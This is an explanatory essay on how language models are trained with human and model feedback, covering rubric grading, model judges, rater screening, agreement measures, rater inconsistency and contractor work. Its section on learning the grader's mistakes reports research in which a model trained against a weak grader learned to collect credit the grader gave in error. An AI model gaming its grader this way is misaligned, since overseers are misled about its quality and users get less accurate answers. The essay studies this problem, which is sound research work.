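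Grading nearly 50,000 criteria by hand for every new model would be very slow, so OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 to read each answer and decide whether it meets a given criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) checked GPT-4.1's grading again on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", so that a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.681.

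This makes the model a fair substitute for one physician, but matching one physician is a low bar. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, and pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on only 75.6 per cent of 911 items. Physicians' disagreements can cancel out when many of them share the grading, but if a single model leans one way on a certain kind of criterion, it does so every time.

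Physicians also do badly when other physicians grade them this way. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese collection in which 141 physicians built 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. Doctors from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases and met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 per cent, according to a separate group of physicians. Eleven current models met between 39.6 and 52.1 per cent, according to a model grader. A list of 30 things to mention favours chatbots because they write down nearly everything, while a busy physician writes down what the patient needs to know, so the higher scores don't show that the models are better doctors.

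### Training on rubrics

HealthBench was built as a test, but a rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the vendor Scale AI tried this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against a rubric specific to that prompt. A person can read and correct the criteria behind these grades, whereas a reward model gives a single unexplained number.

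In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader gives a mark after comparing the answer with a golden answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
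| Rubric written by a model that could see a golden answer | 35.9% |

The bottom two rows are effectively equal, which suggests that an expert can contribute either by writing the criteria or by supplying a good answer from which a model can derive them. When the model had neither, its rubrics were only about as useful as a golden answer without any rubric.

Some parts of the rubrics mattered less than expected. Removing the penalties made no difference to the score, and removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised it slightly. But a model had written these penalties, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that writing a good penalty requires foreseeing how the model will go wrong, which often takes human expertise. An expert who has just spent an hour making the model fail is well placed to write one.

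One of their published examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the golden answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. The model-written rubric awards 5 points for using the formula and deducts only 1 if the answer gives the full amount without mentioning this danger. In one version of the training, the researchers replaced such numbers with fixed weights, which made a penalty almost as important as an essential criterion.

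The main results also have a weakness, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final test. A model that had learned to write answers that this grader scores highly would look better than it was. This can't explain all of the improvement, because rubric training also raised scores by up to 7 per cent, in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions with known answers. But a later study from the same company shows that this problem does occur.

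### Learning the grader's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model with two graders, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and measured how much of that credit all three models rejected.

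| Grader used in training | Subject | Rejected share of new credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout |

Before this training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly given credit on about 10 per cent of the medical criteria. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do regularly what a grader only occasionally rewards by mistake, just as it can amplify raters' slight preferences. On HealthBench, which was not used in the training, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Labs still use weak graders because strong ones cost much more to run.

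Three simple kinds of mistake each made up roughly a third of some 53,000 wrongly credited criteria. With the lesson plan, a grader might credit a criterion that requires the teacher to check who has understood and give extra help to those who haven't, when the plan includes only the check. It might assume that the activities fit into 45 minutes when the plan gives no timings, or accept that pupils compare fractions with different denominators because the lesson is about fractions.

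A better grader does not solve the whole problem, because the rubric may be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger grader and had the three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. When given the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

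This is probably because about 90 per cent of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and only 9 per cent were for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every possible error. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, giving 22.5 per cent of the weight to correctness and omission, though the same pattern appeared there.

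No people took part in that comparison, so physicians might have preferred the longer answers. I doubt it, because model judges usually pick longer answers and here they picked the shorter ones.

### Who writes the criteria

If a model could write good rubrics by itself, labs would need far fewer experts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. It used difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, so that neither answer could influence them.

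Model judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The models were good at checking a prompt's explicit requirements but often missed implied ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs places to rest, although the prompt may not mention them. *RubricRAG* (2026) improved model-written rubrics by showing the model human-written ones for similar questions, but found that the results were still worse than rubrics written by people.

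Many projects therefore have a model write the first draft. Hisada and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the original HealthBench criteria and asked it to adapt them to Japanese medicine, for instance by changing a foreign ambulance number to 119. Specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7 per cent of criteria, kept a plain translation for 14.5 per cent, and rewrote 4.4 per cent from scratch. Two other physicians reviewed each criterion without knowing who had written it. They objected to 5.0 per cent of the model's drafts and 6.7 per cent of the specialists' rewrites.

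The 4.4 per cent is easy to misread, because the model was adapting criteria that physicians had written. The specialists presumably rewrote the hardest items, which would explain why their versions drew slightly more objections. The physicians also read every line. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese project, physicians likewise send a model's draft back with comments until they have nothing left to correct.

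Experts can contribute examples of writing instead of criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a program searched for rubrics that distinguish people's scientific writing from a model's. The score gap between people and GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for the best human writing and 0.37 for the weakest, so the program would have learned very little from mediocre examples.

### AI feedback

Labs used models as judges before they used detailed rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the method to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and learned to imitate the revisions. It then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices.

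The model's choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Even this partial change spared raters from reading a lot of unpleasant text.

In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model makes the judgements. They started with a model trained only to imitate human summaries, then trained one version of it on each kind of feedback. People preferred the AI-feedback version's summaries to the original model's 71 per cent of the time, and the human-feedback version's 73 per cent of the time. They estimated that a model's judgement cost less than a tenth as much as a person's. Summaries are a favourable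 case for AI feedback, however, because everything needed to judge them is in the source text.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, began with 40 million preference pairs, far more than people could check. Human annotators verified a small portion with the help of search engines and language models. Models then used those examples to label similar pairs, and the developers looked for the kinds of pair that the resulting reward model still got wrong so that annotators could concentrate on them. In a second stage, models guided by the human verdicts filtered the remaining millions without further human help. The final training set held 26 million pairs, and the largest reward model, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed much bigger ones on standard tests.

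### Whether people are being removed

In Constitutional AI and RLAIF, a model clearly does work that labs had paid raters to do. It is less clear that this is true of rubric training. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. Checking every criterion separately for each answer takes 2.4 million verdicts for a single pass through the prompts. At one minute per verdict, one person would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. No lab would have paid people to do this, so the model is mostly doing work that would not otherwise be done.

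Spending on experts has grown. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, a job site that now also supplies raters, takes in nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Higher revenue may partly reflect higher fees for specialists rather than more people, and labs don't publish how many raters they use. Still, these figures are evidence against the claim that labs are giving up human judgement.

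The work has changed more clearly than the number of workers:

| Task | What models do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | Draft and adapt them | Write, correct and approve them |
| Scoring answers during training | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Comparing pairs of answers | Label and filter most of them | Verify selected examples |
| Testing the grader | Regrade answers on a large scale | Grade a sample for comparison |
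| Settling disputed criteria | Little | Decide what the standard should be |

Testing the grader can take a lot of expert time. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on more than 52,000 verdicts from physicians to compare it with a commercial grader. In *Xpertbench* (2026), the model judge receives examples of experts' grading before it scores anything. For the Japanese rubrics, a group that included physicians settled every objection and every disagreement over grading.

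Labs appear to need experts continually, but the experts they need change, so this demand does not protect an individual worker. The linguist who ran out of questions that could stump the model had been without work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him, while vendors were advertising for medical experts and teachers.

### Errors that a model grader inherits

A grader applies whatever assumptions its rubric contains. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain translation and found that the grader's verdict changed on 17.7 per cent of the criteria they had modified. Grading the same material twice changed 7.3 per cent of verdicts, so the difference was not just noise. With the translated version, a model could lose marks for advice that was correct in Japan. The two versions still ranked 18 models in much the same order, so the ranking alone would not have revealed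 the problem.

Graders can also inherit raters' tastes, because most of them are chatbots that have been through RLHF themselves. On the difficult pairs in RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini without a rubric chose the better answer only 40.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is not its normal accuracy, because the researchers selected many of those pairs for having a worse answer that looked more impressive, but it shows that length, layout and a confident tone can mislead a model judge as they do people. The official scoring for HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts for the length of the answer, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

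The wording of a criterion may also affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a simple program to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. This is partly because some criteria are easier to meet, since many more answers will use clear language than give an exact dose. The rest could mean that certain phrasings make the grader more likely to say yes.

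Using a second model to check the first may not catch these errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. The Japanese physicians often addressed this by splitting such criteria in two.

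## Selecting, instructing and checking raters

### Whose judgement counts

When raters and a lab's researchers disagree about an answer, the lab has to decide whose judgement counts. That decision affects whom it hires, what it tells them and how it checks their work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to read. They may give evidence, either about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or about public opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the chatbot should behave.

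Suppose raters call a joke offensive and the researchers think it harmless. If the raters are there to extend the researchers' judgement, the researchers can overrule them. If the raters are giving evidence, the researchers have a reason to reconsider. If the raters have authority, the researchers should accept the verdict even if they still disagree.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | How to combine votes |
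|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy? | Compare raters with the designers and with each other | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Majority vote |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not expect agreement | Record how many people took each view |
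| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be able to write this? | Do not expect agreement | Whatever is fair, possibly a majority vote |

Coyne considers two of these roles, extension and authority, incompatible, because raters hired for agreeing with the designers lack the independence that a representative needs. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random from the public.

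Coyne recommends choosing a role for raters according to the quality a lab wants to train. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, so raters who judge tone can extend the designers' taste. Raters who check a drug dose should know about medicine. Coyne would give a representative group the authority to decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy even when the fact is clear. A weakness of this proposal is that the group could vote for a chatbot that withholds a plain fact.

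### Screening for agreement or for good writing

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened candidates to find raters for InstructGPT whose judgement matched their own. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own labels on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average mark of about 6 out of 7. Candidates then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire people by demographic group, so they used these responses to assemble a team with a wide range of knowledge.

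Coyne points out that the last question does not fit with the rest of the test. It is meant to test for knowledge that the researchers may lack, while the agreement tests reward candidates for agreeing with the researchers. A candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

Anthropic's 2022 study took nearly the opposite approach. The researchers started with American workers who held a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, then kept those among the most prolific who held varied and sophisticated conversations with the model. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to spot-check than judgement. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good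 value as a smaller one checked more thoroughly.

Anthropic's researchers later compared about 320 of the raters' choices with their own and found that they matched about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. They suspected that this sample was unrepresentative. The result is poor if the raters were supposed to extend the researchers' judgement. Coyne thinks the raters were there to give evidence, in which case the researchers could have been wrong too. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if the raters made many separate mistakes that partly cancelled out in training.

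Instructions can also leave the raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne criticises this instruction because it doesn't specify whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That question encourages raters to use their own taste, although they had been hired because their taste matched the researchers'. Raters who interpret such instructions differently will disagree even if they all work carefully.

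A company may also describe its raters as independent or representative after selecting them for agreement with its staff. Coyne warns that this can make the raters seem responsible for a harmful answer when the company has kept most of the control.

Clear instructions seem to change the reasons that raters give. Nvidia told the raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) to concentrate on substance, and a language model then classified their written explanations. Only 5.9 per cent mentioned style, and 1.4 per cent mentioned how well the answer matched the user's views or similar factors. The explanations are weaker evidence of what influenced the raters' choices, because people who know which reasons count tend to write those down.

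### Test items, second opinions and time logs

*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists three ways to estimate whether raters are reliable: measuring how often they agree, giving them items with known answers, and using contracts that compare raters with each other. If the results are poor, a lab can retrain the raters or discard their work.

Test items work best when they look like ordinary tasks. Suppose a vendor hides 20 comparisons with known answers among a rater's work and requires 16 correct. Someone who guesses has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. But a rater who is right 85 per cent of the time will fail about one time in six, so a vendor that dismisses people after one failed test will lose some good raters. Test items also need answers that nobody would dispute, so they reveal little about how a rater handles difficult cases.

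Labs can have several people judge the same item to see whether a rater agrees with others. They can also show one rater the same item twice, without saying so, to see whether the rater is consistent. Both kinds of repeated rating are expensive, because a lab that collects three judgements per item can afford only a third as many items.

Reviewers check a rater's work and can correct or reject it. For *HelpSteer2*, the vendor Scale AI had at least two people review each judgement, in addition to automatic checks. It also removed raters whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Reviewers who see the first verdict may be inclined to accept it, so their review is less informative than an independent rating.

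Time logs help identify raters who cannot have read the answers in full. At 240 words a minute, two 500-word answers take just over four minutes to read, so a rater who chooses between them in 40 seconds has skipped most of the text. A long time is harder to interpret, since the rater may have been checking facts or taking a break. InstructGPT's rating screen displayed the total time spent, and some vendors now use software that monitors workers more closely. Strict time limits can cause the carelessness that the logs are meant to detect, and raters have complained of having too little time to check facts.

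Raters' standards may also change during a long project. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks, in which raters judge the same reference items so that a lab can compare their standards.

### What agreement measures

Suppose that one of two answers is always better, and that two raters each pick it 85 per cent of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

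agreement = (0.85 × 0.85) + (0.15 × 0.15) = 0.745

Two fairly good raters therefore agree on only 74.5 per cent of items. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, two people tossing coins would agree on half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Here kappa is (0.745 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.49. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is rare. If two raters each flag 5 per cent of answers as harmful at random, they agree on 90.5 per cent of answers because both usually flag nothing, but their kappa is zero.

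A vote among several raters removes many independent mistakes. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + (3 × 0.85² × 0.15) = 0.939

If three raters are each right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. The vote helps less when the same answers mislead all three. Suppose that in one comparison out of five, the worse answer is so well written that each rater has only a 30 per cent chance of rejecting it, while on the other four each rater is right 98.75 per cent of the time. Each rater's average accuracy is still 85 per cent, but the majority vote is right only about 84 per cent of the time.

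| | Independent mistakes | Shared weakness for good writing |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 85% | 85% |
| Two raters agree | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| A majority of three is right | 93.9% | 84.3% |

The raters with a shared weakness agree more often than the others, but their vote is slightly less accurate than a single rater's judgement. On the misleading fifth of items, voting lowers accuracy from 30 to about 22 per cent. A lab that looked only at agreement would prefer these raters.

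InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If one answer were always better and mistakes were independent, each rater would have been right about 84 per cent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The screened raters therefore did not agree with each other more than the unscreened ones, although the test measured candidates' agreement with the researchers rather than with each other. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons.

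Researchers report much higher agreement for more recent datasets, partly because they calculate it after cleaning the data. For HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Nvidia kept the three closest judgements of up to five and the vendor removed unreliable work. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890. They also kept the three closest of three to five judgements, then discarded items on which those three differed by more than two points. They removed any item that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer.

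Keeping only the closest judgements raises agreement even if nobody has read the answers. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, so the three closest always agree perfectly. Nvidia's raters were not choosing at random, and some had to have a relevant degree or work experience. Discarding outliers may also have improved the labels. But the 0.890 figure measures agreement only among the judgements Nvidia kept, while InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent is how often raters agreed before anyone removed outliers.

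The two figures also treat disagreements differently. Nvidia's version of kappa gives large differences much more weight than small ones. It penalises two raters who pick different winners by a slight margin no more than two who pick the same winner but disagree over whether it is slightly or much better. InstructGPT's percentage is easier to interpret as a measure of how often two people would choose the same answer.

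### What a majority vote discards

Having raters vote makes sense if their disagreements are just errors. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether disagreements about toxicity are just errors. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in roughly 85 per cent of cases.

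Agreement was low even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within these groups. Ratings also differed between groups, with men rating the same answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers.

The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in five ways:

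| What the models learned from | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since few answers had unanimous ratings. But the amount of data cannot explain why averages worked better than the first person's ratings, because both methods give one label per answer. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, a majority vote discards the third opinion, but an average reflects it.

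A language model that agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers. Keeping dissenting ratings may also be more useful for toxicity than for other subjects, because one rater may notice an insult that two others don't recognise. The result gives less reason to keep minority views on factual questions, such as the boiling point of water.

### Whether raters have a preference at all

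Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have no opinion before a lab asks for one. Every method of combining ratings assumes that they do have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the wording can change their answers.

To check whether a rater has a settled preference, a lab can show the same item again later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. Someone with a settled preference should answer consistently. Most training datasets do not allow such tests, because the same person seldom rates the same answer twice.

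One that does is PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They sorted these by their probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
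| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| A faulty measurement | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political judgement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Sorting the cases involved judgement, and because the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, they do not show how common each cause is. Some of the variation may also come from the scale. A rater who doesn't know what a score of 50 means for a greeting might still consistently prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one.

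The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts by how harmful they were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

Inconsistent raters also tended to find prompts less harmful. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If their errors had been random, in both directions, removing them should have had less effect.

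This does not show that the new verdicts were better. Removing inconsistent raters could favour people who call everything dangerous, since a rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The comparison of wordings used only seven pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were similar rather than identical, so a rater who scored them differently might have noticed a real difference. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model, and they call it an open question.

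Researchers found that inconsistency was hard to predict from people's background, politics or personality, so a lab could not easily avoid it when hiring. It also persisted among people who passed attention checks. Labs could respond by repeating a small share of items in every project, which costs much less than repeating all of them.

Consistency tests cannot detect a rater who has a stable but different idea of the task. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each will repeat their own ratings next week, and the lab may mistake their different readings of the word for different values.

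### Strain as a possible bias

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, sets out the hypothesis that working conditions can change what raters prefer. They suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to favour answers offering immediate sympathy and unconditional support, especially when a prompt concerns distress or loss. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, and a vote among them will not remove the shift.

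Suppose strain affects 20 per cent of judgements and, in those, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. An even split between two answers would become 53 to 47, giving the comforting one a reward advantage of about 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training to the mathematical optimum would more than triple the odds that the chatbot gives the comforting answer rather than the other.

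Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For raters in groups of equal size, the usual correction is:

effective number = number of raters ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a lab gets about as much information as it would from 48 independent raters (1,000 ÷ 20.9). Adding people from the same groups therefore gives it less independent information than it might expect, although the correlation does not create the bias.

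These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has directly measured such a correlation among RLHF raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain has altered preference data. Published evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate or label disturbing content, which some RLHF raters may also do. A chatbot's warmth could equally be a deliberate choice by its developer.

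Labs may already keep the records needed to test the hypothesis. If it is right, raters' choices should change with the length of a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and the choices of raters working under the same conditions should change together. If the change disappears once researchers account for the topic, the model version and any new instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

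### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Some raters pass their work to a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that a large minority of the crowdworkers they had hired to summarise text had used a language model to do it. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects described more recent cases, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for it. One contractor admitted to needing "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

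Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and some contractors review the work of others. According to internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. They may not use AI either, even to translate or to correct their grammar. To spot raters' AI use, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reasons presumably also makes a mistaken accusation harder to answer.

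Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the lab doesn't know which judgements came from a model, and some of the model's judgements may end up among the human ratings that the lab uses to test its AI graders. Labs openly use AI feedback themselves, but in that case they choose the model, write the instructions and can test the results against human ratings.

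Checks based on agreement may even favour raters who consult a chatbot, because those who use the same one will tend to agree with each other, including on its mistakes. Reviewers can look for suspicious phrases in a written explanation, but not in a bare choice between two answers.

A fourth worker, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox they had deliberately chosen the worst answer, or chosen at random, to sabotage the training. The worker doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

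Steady sabotage is easier to detect than guessing. A saboteur who can identify the better answer 85 per cent of the time but always chooses the other one would agree with an honest rater of the same ability on only 25.5 per cent of comparisons, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A lab could reverse the saboteur's choices and use them. A saboteur who deliberately chose the wrong answer in only a fifth of comparisons would agree with the honest rater about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for two honest raters. Over 100 shared items, a less careful rater could produce the same result.

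A lab can often narrow down what has gone wrong by comparing a rater's choices both with other people's and with that rater's own choices on repeated items. For choices between two answers, one would expect these patterns:

| Problem | Agreement with others | Agreement with own earlier choices | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | About 50% | About 50% | Very fast work and many failed test items |
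| Always choosing the worse answer | Far below 50% | High | Scores below chance on test items |
| Letting a chatbot choose | Normal or high | Usually high | Fast work and similar wording across raters |
| Having no opinion | Low on certain items | Low on the same items | Good results on clear test items |
| Reading the instructions differently | Low | High | Disagreement follows a pattern, such as always favouring the kinder answer |
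| Strain or fatigue | Lower, unless everyone is affected | Falls over time | Changes follow long sessions or upsetting material |
| A bias that all raters share | High | High | None until someone compares the ratings with an outside standard |

A rater with unusual values would produce the same pattern of ratings as one who has misread the instructions. The lab would have to ask the rater to explain them, because clearer instructions would correct a misunderstanding but might suppress a legitimate minority view.

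### When a few people supply most of the labels

Hundreds of other raters have not always outweighed a single person, as the saboteur assumed they would. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most of the studies had used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. In Anthropic's 2022 study, about 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the data. For WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, five people supplied half.

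Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons in its three batches. If those 20 people made 80 per cent of the comparisons throughout, each made about 6,500 on average, or 4 per cent of the total. They also wrote the messages that the model answered, so a prolific rater strongly influenced both the subjects it learned about and which answers won. If only one of them asked about poetry, the reward model would have learned that person's taste in poems.

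Researchers can test whether a reward model has learned more than the preferences of particular raters by leaving some raters out of its training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of the fifth group 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for raters in the training groups. The small difference suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. However, all the raters had followed the same instructions and passed the same screening test, so the experiment could not show how well those preferences matched anyone else's.

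Recent projects have used many more people. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, and Ali and colleagues collected ratings of only five answers from each participant. Using many raters limits each person's influence, but it gives them less practice and makes it impractical for researchers to discuss difficult cases with them individually. A small, well-trained team is therefore reasonable for applying a company's judgement about tone, but 20 people are too few to represent the public.

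Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of workforce produced a dataset. Kirk and colleagues found that only nine of the 50 language model papers they examined most closely documented their raters well. They recommend attaching an anonymous rater identifier to every rating, so that other researchers can see how many ratings each person gave and whether the results change without the most prolific raters.

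## Pay, time limits and secrecy

### Who pays the rater

OpenAI hired some of InstructGPT's raters itself, through an online marketplace. Large technology companies now buy much of this work from vendors, which may subcontract part of it. GlobalLogic, which is owned by Hitachi, supplies raters for Google. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it employs some of its raters directly, while at least seven staffing firms employ the rest. Someone who rates Gemini's answers may therefore work for Digitive, a staffing firm with a contract with GlobalLogic, which in turn has a contract with Google. People doing the same task can work on different terms. The staffing firms' temporary employees get no paid holidays, and their contractors get neither paid holidays nor sick pay.

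In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva mapped these suppliers for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30. Of these, 18 appear to work for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. The true number is probably higher, because the map relies on public sources. Outsourcing firms such as Appen and Telus Digital typically employ or contract people to serve a client. Platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI offer projects or single tasks to a large pool of people online, whom they generally treat as independent contractors.

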